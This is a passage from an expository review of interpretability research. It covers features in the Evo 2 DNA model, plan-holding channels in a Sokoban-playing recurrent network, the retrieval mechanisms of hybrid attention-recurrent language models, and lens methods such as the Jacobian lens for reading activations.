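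Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on genomes from all domains of life and can process up to a million letters at once. *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), by Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked with Arc, describes features from layer 26 of the model's smaller, 32-layer version. Some were active in sequences that code for proteins, and others in genes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins. Goodfire also found features for alpha helices and beta sheets, common shapes in folded proteins, although the model's only input is DNA. It illustrated these by showing their activity on a predicted three-dimensional structure of an *E. coli* protein.

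Another feature seemed to detect prophages, which are virus genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. Goodfire had chosen layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection, so tests by other groups are valuable. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active at the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active mainly elsewhere.

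Lindsey and colleagues scored the methods with a correlation coefficient on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After they smoothed the signal and merged nearby detections, the feature scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature carries information about prophages, but not reliably enough to treat its name as a definition.

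Part of the disagreement may come from the annotations. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two of their genome models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely prophages. Many others appeared to be different kinds of mobile DNA or had only weak signs of a virus. "Prophage" might therefore be too narrow a name for the feature, but the researchers did not test whether it responds to mobile DNA in general.

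### A plan stored in grid maps

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The best-studied network that plays it, DRC(3,3), has about 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and error from rewards, with no built-in planning procedure. Its recurrent state consists of 96 grid maps, or channels, in three layers of 32, and each map has one number for every square of the 10 × 10 board. Before each move, the network passes through its three layers three times and updates the maps with 3 × 3 filters.

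In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the agent's future moves from this state. The probes also worked on a differently shaped network, with one layer that runs nine times per move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found that the moves can be read from individual maps of DRC(3,3) without a probe.

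They call these maps path channels. A high value on a square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later be pushed right. Twenty channels give the direction of box moves, ten give the direction of the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining 37, eight hold the next move, eight mark mostly targets, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, while others represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the short-term channel represents it.

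To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from the current board and the agent's later moves. They first corrected for the channels' maps being shifted by up to two squares relative to the board. For the box channels, the predictions had a correlation of 66% with the actual values, compared with below 20% when they used the current board alone.

### How the filters build a plan

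The filters between these channels encode how a push changes a box's position. In the "box right" map, one filter adds a share of each square's value to the square on its right. If the plan moves a box right from one square, this filter extends the plan by another push to the right. Another filter works in the opposite direction, extending the plan backwards from the target. Weaker filters connect the maps for different directions, which allows a route to turn.

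Suppose a box is at row 1, column 1, its target is at row 3, column 3, and a wall fills the square between them. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. In this simplified version of a level that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, the active squares (row, column) would be:

| Stage | "Box down" map | "Box right" map |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,1) and (2,3) | (1,1) and (3,2) |
| Both routes extended | (1,1), (2,1), (1,3) and (2,3) | (1,1), (1,2), (3,1) and (3,2) |
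| One route chosen | (1,1) and (2,1) | (3,1) and (3,2) |

At the start, filters that respond to the colours of the box and the target activate the squares next to or under them. The extension filters then fill in both routes, while negative values at the target and at walls stop the routes from extending past them. On the box's square, the "down" and "right" maps suppress each other. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right", so its route remains and the other fades.

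In the traced level, the network settled on its first push during the second time step, while still extending the routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the "down" and "right" maps suppress each other, both routes stayed active. This changed the account in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which had found no evidence that the network held several plans at once or had a way to choose between them.

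The extension filters also let the network abandon a route that runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back along the squares that led to it, and another route can take over. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at such a wall positive, and the network planned a path straight through it. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at points where a planned move had suddenly weakened beside a negative square. This prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones, where negative values also come from competition between directions.

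### Erasing and redirecting the plan

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous values to zero and let the network recompute them from the most recent picture alone. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next.

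| Channels erased | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Because the groups differ in size, the middle row compares the effects of erasing equal numbers of channels. Erasing path channels still had about four times the effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels, 99.7% for channels that spread the next move over the whole board, and only 53.2% for the agent channels, which affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box. Edits based on the probes from 2024 had succeeded in 82.5% of cases for box moves and 20.7% for agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. These rates are generous,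 since an edit counted as a success if any of the alternative directions worked. Averaged over directions, the box probe's success rate was 49.3%.

The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, but no channel appears to record a route's length. A test by Taufeeque and colleagues shows why the label "shortest path" would be wrong. In one level, they started the network with a 13-step route and a 7-step route already drawn in its state, each two squares short of completion, and the network chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. In normal play, shorter routes tend to win because the filters finish them sooner.

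### Extra time to think

Because the filters extend a plan only a little at a time, the network should benefit from extra time before its first move. Showing it the opening position repeatedly, without carrying out its moves, provides this time and raises the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The two papers by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on the amount of extra time. The earlier one gives six extra steps, while the later one mentions ten repetitions of the opening position.

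Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used probes to follow the plan during these steps and found that it became longer and more accurate. The gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The agent also gains thinking time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step incurs a small penalty. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves, and forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. The circles therefore seem to matter mainly because they give the agent time to compute.

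On boards larger than those used in training, the plan fades before it reaches the target. The original network solved zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the filters that update the recurrent state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. A larger multiplier could leave the plan stuck in a loop. They also found path channels and extension filters in four more networks trained from different random weights, though all had the same architecture. Their account doesn't explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan.

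### Checking a name against the world

A channel's label in Sokoban can be checked against a record of the game. If a "box right" channel is active on a square and the box later leaves that square upwards, the label was wrong in that case, and such errors can be counted. Motif databases provide a similar check because biologists compiled them without reference to the network. Because of that independence, researchers could find filters that detect only fragments of motifs, and could test the prophage feature on genomes that Goodfire had not used as examples.

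Researchers seldom have a comparable record for checking their interpretations of text filters. The labels on Yelp reviews confirm that a filter supports the positive class, but there is no catalogue of phrase types that could show whether a name such as "intensified praise" is too broad.

Even in a game-playing network, a channel's meaning can be ambiguous. An active "box right" channel could represent a forecast that the box will move right, an instruction to push it there, or an estimate that the push is worth making. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the channels as a plan but also compare them to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. As long as the agent carries out its plan, records of its moves fit both descriptions.

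## How attention and recurrence share the work of retrieval

Unlike the Sokoban network, which moves information with a single kind of mixer, a hybrid language model has both recurrence and softmax attention. Either could in principle carry a fact from earlier in a text to the position where the model uses it, a task researchers call in-context retrieval. Exact recall is hard for a fixed-size recurrent state, and attention does most of the lookup, but in several hybrids the recurrent layers determine what it searches for.

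### Gather and aggregate heads

Multiple-choice questions answered by letter test retrieval as well as knowledge. A model may have learned that the central node of a wireless network is an access point, but it still has to find the letter beside "Access Point" in the list. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, separated the two demands in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, by removing layers one at a time from the end. Scores on tests of general knowledge fell steadily. The score on MMLU, which requires a letter as the answer, hardly changed until they removed layer 17 (counting from 0), then dropped sharply.

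They kept the network up to that layer and switched off all but one attention head in layer 16 and one in layer 17. The pruned network still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Disabling either of the two remaining heads lowered the score to about 25%, no better than guessing among the four answer letters, while the knowledge scores stayed at 39%.

The head in layer 16 is a gather head. At the line break that ends each option, it attends to the option's tokens and condenses, say, "B. Access Point" into one vector. The head in layer 17 is an aggregate head. From the end of the prompt, it attends to the four line breaks, most strongly to the one after the right option, and copies what the gather head stored there. Induction uses the same two steps, except that its previous-token head stores one token instead of a whole segment.

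To test this description, Bick and colleagues let the gather head attend only to tokens within the same option, and the aggregate head only to the line breaks. The pruned network scored as well on MMLU as the intact model.

The fall to 25% occurred in a network with few other parts that could take over. In the full Llama-3.1-8B, the same heads mattered less. When the prompt contained a dictionary of 20 key–value pairs, the model gave the right value 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

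### Smoother versions in Mamba models

A Mamba layer has no attention weights, but unrolling its recurrence gives a comparable matrix, so Bick and colleagues could look for gather and aggregate heads there too. They pruned two recurrent models in the same way. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, meaning it was trained to imitate that transformer. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba, whose heads are much smaller. The table gives MMLU scores after pruning.

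| Model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Both | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

The recurrent models needed more heads than Llama and still scored lower. Their weights were also smoother, with gather heads picking up tokens from neighbouring options and aggregate heads putting weight on tokens near the line breaks as well as on the line breaks. After removal, only Llama's scores were near-random, although Bick and colleagues describe all three models' scores that way. The recurrent models scored well above 25% with either half alone, so their two halves depend on each other less strictly.

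Bick and colleagues located the weakness more precisely in another experiment. They trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama, then put the layers together. The combined model almost matched Llama on knowledge (64% against 69%) but scored only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. Restoring one original Llama layer at a time usually had little effect on the MMLU score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head described above raised it to 44%, so that head accounted for much of the gain.

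Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues blocked nine selected attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the last position only, so the heads could still gather information elsewhere in the prompt. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The intact recurrent layers did not make up for the drop in MMLU.

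How much these heads matter also depends on how a question is asked. After Bick and colleagues disabled 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its score on a set of science questions fell from 54.9% to 47.3% in a version where it only had to rate the answers, and from 84.3% to 49.3% in a conversational version.

### Keeping ten attention heads

If retrieval depends on so few heads, a hybrid should need only those. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much disabling each one reduced accuracy on the dictionary task. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the new model to imitate the original. The middle columns of the table give average scores as a percentage of the original transformer's.

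| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tests | Retrieval-heavy tests | Accuracy on the dictionary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 49% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 101% | 95% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 102% | 96% | 99.3% |
| 512 | 103% | 98% | 99.4% |

The dictionary task is one of the five retrieval-heavy tests, which gave the ranking an advantage on that test, but the gain extended beyond it. Accuracy on extracting facts from web pages rose from 27.7% with no attention heads to 71.1% with ten, compared with 78.6% for the original. Which heads a hybrid keeps matters more than how many, because hybrids that kept every head in three or four evenly spaced layers, 96 to 128 heads in all, reached between 82% and 98% of the original's retrieval score, depending on which layers they kept.

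Because attention handled most of the retrieval, the recurrent state could be smaller. In a model with 20 attention heads, cutting the state to an eighth of its size lowered the retrieval score from 96% to 90% of the original model's. Halving it again lowered the score to 81%, and accuracy on the dictionary task fell to 72.6%. A few recurrent heads still mattered for retrieval. In one hybrid, disabling any one of 5 recurrent heads, out of 492, brought accuracy on the dictionary task below 70%. The method has been tried only on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and one synthetic task may miss heads that other kinds of retrieval need.

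### A recurrent layer that builds the query

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) zeroed all attention heads in three hybrid models (Jamba-Mini and two sizes of RecurrentGemma). The models could no longer find a fact hidden in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text. Michalak and Abreu concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. The experiment shows that these models need attention to retrieve, but it doesn't show whether attention needs help from the recurrent layers.

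In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen studied what that help might be. They gave models eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and then asked for the value of one key. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers, each followed by one softmax attention layer. When they cut the model off after each layer in turn, it chose among the eight values at random until they included layer 19, a softmax attention layer. They call this layer the reader.

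They then ablated each recurrent block by zeroing its mixers' output at every position. In a separate interchange intervention, they replaced that output at the last position with the output from a prompt with the same dictionary but a different key to look up.

The opening block, layers 0 to 2, which Zeng and colleagues call the Encode block, preserves the identity of the tokens. Zeroing it reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, but replacing its output at the last position never redirected the answer. The researchers also changed entries in the dictionary, for instance from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", and restored the block's original output at the changed words. In 98% of cases, the model answered as if the entry had not changed.

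Restoring the original input embeddings worked in every case, so the Encode block need not add information about which token is which. A linear map applied to each token separately could replace the whole block without loss of retrieval accuracy. This replacement raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block must affect more than retrieval. Zeng and colleagues compare the Encode block to a gather head, but the comparison is loose because a gather head combines several tokens, which the linear map cannot do.

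Zeng and colleagues call layers 16 to 18, the block just before the reader, the Address block. When they replaced its output at the last position with the output from another prompt, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 97% to 99% of cases across three prompt formats. No other single block had this effect.

The Address block mainly supplies the reader's query rather than its keys. Zeng and colleagues tested this by computing one of them with the block and the other without it. The reader still gave the most weight to the right entry in every prompt when the keys were computed without the block, but in only about half of the prompts when the query was.

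This block gets the information about which entry to look up from its recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the three Address layers from one to the other, and let the model process the last token normally. This redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token instead had no effect, and neither did copying the states of two other blocks.

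In the prompt about mango, the Encode block keeps the tokens distinguishable. By the end of the question, the Address block's state contains information that identifies "mango", and the block uses this information to write a vector at the last position. The reader turns this vector into a query, attends to the mango entry and retrieves "wood".

### Moving the Address block to another model

IBM's Granite-4.0-H family of hybrids uses Mamba-2 where Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps between the activations of the two families and moved Address blocks across without retraining either model. Granite4.0-1B answered 92% of questions correctly with the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B in place of its own, compared with 1% when the block was missing. Accuracy was 24% with a fitted linear map in the same place, and 28% with the transferred block's recurrent mixers zeroed. Most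 of the recovered accuracy therefore depended on the recurrence.

The block from Qwen3.5-9B likewise gave Granite4.0-7B an accuracy of 94%. The reverse transfer worked poorly. Granite4.0-7B spreads the computation over two blocks with a softmax layer between them, and inserting both blocks into Qwen3.5-9B without that layer gave 46%, compared with 35% without any block. For this comparison, Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19, where the intact model scores 75%.

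They also looked for Address blocks in six sizes of Qwen3.5. The scores below are averages over the three prompt formats. For example, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy after removal was 100% on two formats and 76% on the third, so its score is 92%.

| Parameters | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by replacing their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1 | 6% | 99% |
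| 2 billion | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27 billion | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35 billion, of which 3 billion active | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the four smaller models, one block guides three readers because later readers get the query from the earliest reader. In the two largest, later readers do not get the query this way, and different blocks guide different readers. Size alone does not explain how much accuracy a model loses after removal, since the largest model lost much more than the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Zeng and colleagues do not resolve that comparison.

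### Why removal and replacement disagree

Removing the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 100% on the main prompt format because two later softmax layers recovered the answer. However, the share of the reader's attention on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, and the model's preference for the right value over an alternative halved. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the block's role, even though its output controls the answer almost every time.

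Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a weaker signal that also indicates the requested key, carried by the recurrent blocks after the Address block. While the Address block is present, its stronger signal determines what all the readers look up. When it is removed, the weaker signal is enough for the later readers. If several components carry the same information, removing one can therefore give completely different results from replacing it, because removal tests what the model can do without the component and replacement tests what the component determines while everything else is running.

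Replacing a component's output can also fail to reveal that the component matters. In Granite4.0-7B, replacing the output of the earlier Address block redirected the reader that follows it but changed at most 6% of answers, because another reader still followed the original prompt. Replacing the outputs of both Address blocks changed 90% to 100% of answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, replacing any one of the Address block's three layers changed no answers, but replacing the whole block changed nearly all of them.

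Researchers had already seen such backup in transformers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, after one attention layer was removed, another increased its effect on the output. Some MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also began to lower it less. In middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the score caused by the removal.

It is tempting to describe this as a backup that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is already there in the intact network. They studied how four transformers judge statements as true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgement, and varied the signal in these neurons gradually. Let λ be the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact network, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite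 answer. They propose that a later component's contribution to the right answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. Suppose they are 1 and −2. In the intact network, the component contributes 1 − 2 = −1, so it works against the right answer. Without the signal, it contributes 1. Someone who compared only these two cases might think the component had started to help because of the damage, but at λ = 0.5 it contributes 0, as a fixed proportional response predicts.

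Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative γ. A line fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ in other components.

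In the explanation for Qwen3.5-9B, the later readers' signal also exists before anyone removes the Address block, but these readers support the answer instead of opposing it. Zeng and colleagues did not vary the Address block's signal gradually, so we don't know whether the readers respond in proportion to its loss.

### What else the recurrent state carries

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests which memory two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, use to look up items from a context. After a model read the context, the experimenters kept either the keys and values stored in its attention layers or its recurrent state, but not both, and then gave it the question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their lookup accuracy with only the keys and values, but could not look up any items with only the recurrent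 state.

The result was the opposite when the models were told to answer in a particular language. The recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of their ability to follow this instruction, while the attention store alone preserved about 1%. A model with only the attention store could still name the requested language when asked, but it replied in English.

Part of these losses may be damage from the reset itself, as with other ablations. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention store from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the attention store's context in the language specified in the recurrent state's context.

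This seems to conflict with the Address block, whose recurrent state controls which value the model retrieves. But Afendulev and colleagues saved the memories before the model read the question, while Zeng and colleagues copied the states afterwards. So a recurrent state can carry the key the model has to look up, even if the model cannot get the value from that state.

The recurrent state also contributes more to some questions than to others. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about long documents, and it answered 30.2% correctly. Accuracy fell to 20.2% when information from the document could reach the question only through attention, and to 5.1% when it could do so only through recurrence. Attention alone preserved 63% of the accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the document, but 46% on the others. Ordinary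 fine-tuning on questions about long documents raised accuracy with attention alone to 25.0% and left accuracy with recurrence alone almost unchanged at 5.0%. Adding training passes in which attention to the document was blocked improved overall accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points on average, so the model had been making less use of its recurrent state than it could.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

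Some questions require two lookups. If a prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is has to find Alice before it can find the garden. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into a second prompt that put Alice somewhere else. The model should name Alice's location from the first prompt if the copied vector already contained the answer, but look up her location in the second prompt and name that if the vector only identified Alice.

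In all twelve models they tested, copying from earlier layers made the model look Alice up again, while copying from after a late attention layer made it favour the old location. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this change, although only 4 of its 28 token mixers are attention layers. Recurrent layers carried the information about Alice to that point, much as the Address block does in Qwen3.5.

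Kale and colleagues then tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. They replaced these layers' states with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the prediction towards Alice's place in the altered story, multiplying its odds relative to the original answer by up to 2.7. The shift was usually too small to change the answer. When they also removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of cases in which Nemotron-H answered with the place from the altered story rose by 22 percentage points.

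This is evidence against the general claim that recurrent layers in hybrids retrieve nothing. It does not contradict what Michalak and Abreu saw in RecurrentGemma, one of the three hybrids that showed no effect here. RecurrentGemma's state is a vector in which each number is updated separately, with no key–value products for a query to match. The other two hybrids do have such products, so architecture doesn't fully explain why the effect was missing. One of them, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, is the parent of a smaller model that did show the effect.

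### Whether different architectures share a mechanism

Arora and colleagues trained networks of at most three layers on synthetic recall tasks and found that attention performed recall in two layers and Mamba in one. Bick and colleagues studied full-size pretrained language models on natural benchmarks and saw a single mechanism in both transformers and Mamba models. They attribute the conflict to these differences between the experiments.

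The synthetic test alone cannot be the reason, because Bick and colleagues also used a synthetic dictionary task and found that the same heads mattered there. The reason may instead be the training. Arora and colleagues' own results show that a small network's mechanism can easily change with the task. Mamba without its convolution learned two-layer induction on one task and nothing on another. A mechanism found in such a network may therefore be a poor guide to what the same architecture learns from ordinary text.

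Both accounts of Mamba also include a step that combines tokens and a step that looks up the result. Bick and colleagues describe the small Mamba networks as retrieving directly, but the convolution in those networks first joins the key to its value. The accounts differ on whether the two steps happen in one layer or two. One possible reason is that an exam option can be much longer than the four tokens Mamba's filter covers, so a pretrained model may need another layer to condense it. The harder task with nested phrases is some evidence against this explanation, because the pairs there can also be far apart and Mamba still used the same mechanism as before.

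The case for a shared mechanism is weaker than the number of models suggests. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama, so it is no surprise that its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers. That leaves Falcon-Mamba as the only independent recurrent model. The pruning experiments also show that a few heads are enough for a good score, but they don't show that the full model depends on those heads. When Bick and colleagues disabled 30 retrieval heads in the full Llamba-8B, its MMLU score fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.1% to 38.7%. They take this to mean that Llamba spreads retrieval over many weak heads, but Llamba could also retrieve in some other way.

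The Address block's transfer from Qwen3.5 to Granite is better evidence that separately trained models can converge. But both models use softmax attention for the lookup, so the transfer does not show that a purely recurrent model retrieves the way a transformer does. Testing Bick and colleagues' explanation directly would require training the same architectures on the same task at several depths, or applying Arora and colleagues' interventions to pretrained models. The existing comparison changes depth, training data and method together.

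## Reading the content of internal states

The experimenters who copied the Address block's state from one prompt to another already knew what to look for, because they had chosen the key. But when a model reads an email or checks code, nobody knows in advance what its activations contain. A lens turns an activation into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary, and the top few words can serve as a rough description of what the activation contains.

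### From an activation to a list of words

A language model makes its prediction by normalising the final vector of the residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, which gives every vocabulary token a score. The logit lens applies the same steps to the stream at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This requires no training, but it assumes that a direction in the stream represents the same word at layer ℓ as at the final layer. In early layers the assumption often fails and the ranking makes no sense.

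The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, drops this assumption. For each layer, it learns a linear map plus a constant to predict the model's final output from that layer's activation. The new assumption is that a good prediction of the output is also a good description of the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measured how the final activation responds to a small change in the earlier one. The matrix of these responses is a Jacobian, as in fixed-point analysis. They computed it on 1,000 prompts resembling the text used to train language models and took the average:

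J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of (∂h_(final,t') / ∂h_(ℓ,t))

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here t is the position of the activation and t' is the same position or a later one. Because later positions count, a word can rank high if the model might output it several tokens later. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep a general tendency to output the word and remove effects specific to one text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, therefore assumes that one linear map per layer is good enough for every text. It also assumes that the interesting concepts correspond to single tokens.

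A made-up example shows how the lenses can disagree. At a middle layer, a model marks a text as being about France by setting the first number of the stream, h, to 1. Otherwise h is 0, and one text in ten is about France. At the end, the model reads "the" from the first number, "France" from the second and "Paris" from the third. The layers in between erase the first number, copy h to the second and write ReLU(h − 0.5) to the third. For a text about France, the middle activation is (1, 0, 0) and the final one is (0, 1, 0.5). Before normalisation, the lenses give these scores:

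| Lens | "the" | "France" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jacobian lens | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The logit lens reads the mark in the wrong coordinates. The tuned lens predicts the final activation exactly, so its prediction includes "Paris", which the model has not yet computed at the middle layer. The Jacobian lens gives "Paris" only 0.1, because a small change in h affects the third number only if h is above 0.5, as it is in a tenth of the texts.

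In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives this kind of explanation for the J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens. The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come mostly from taking later tokens into account, since versions restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

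### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the representations that the J-lens picks out do anything besides prepare words for output. They took their predictions from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. They looked for the functions of such a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

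Each vocabulary token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the stream that raises the token's score. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of these vectors can add up to. The number must be small because a vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so without this limit the vectors could probably add up to any activation.

To test what a representation does, the researchers swapped the activation's components along two J-lens vectors. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes what happened on several prompts:

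| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | soccer and rugby | soccer | rugby |
| Give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs | spider and ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France and China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish and French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
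| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish and French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The second task is the most informative, since "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping France and China also changed the answers about language, continent and currency, so several later computations must use the same representation. The swap had no effect on the last task, but a model has to use the fact that a passage is in Spanish to continue it, so that information must also be present in some form outside the J-space.

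Another set of prompts tested whether Claude could control its internal states. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" and "fruits" ranked high at the intermediate layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. When they told it not to think about something, the concept was less prominent than when they told it to think about it, but much more prominent than when they didn't mention it.

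At any moment, the J-space contains a few dozen concepts and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity, though the share depends partly on how many vectors an analyst allows. Removing its most active contents throughout a text left Claude fluent and about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions and extracting facts from a passage. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its summaries and rhymed verse became worse than those of a much smaller intact model. Because only some abilities suffered, the losses are hard to explain as general damage from the ablation.

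### Other explanations and a partial replication

Swapping a concept in a two-step question could change the answer even if the model takes no intermediate step. If the model represents Paris as roughly "Frenchness" plus "capital city", swapping France for China would edit the answer directly. Nanda considers this unlikely for Claude because swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should then work about equally well, but swapping the intermediate concept worked much better in the relevant layers.

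Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The J-lens recovered intermediate concepts in translation and typo correction. Swaps weakly affected what the model reported. In two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, so the simpler explanation may be right for that model or for those questions. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or because the new test sets contained mistakes.

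Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". In the replication, these tokens ranked high after puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks in verse. They did so less often when the context made the genre clear. A lens restricted to English words might have missed this pattern. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to detect a pun, though removing them had little effect. Nanda treats the finding as preliminary because steering can break a model in other ways.

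### What the workspace comparison leaves out

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain, see close parallels between the brain's workspace and the J-space in their flexible use, limited capacity and many connections to the rest of the network. They also suggested further tests, and one that Gurnee and colleagues then carried out shows that the same representation can matter for one use and not for another. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing "France" from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under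 both instructions.

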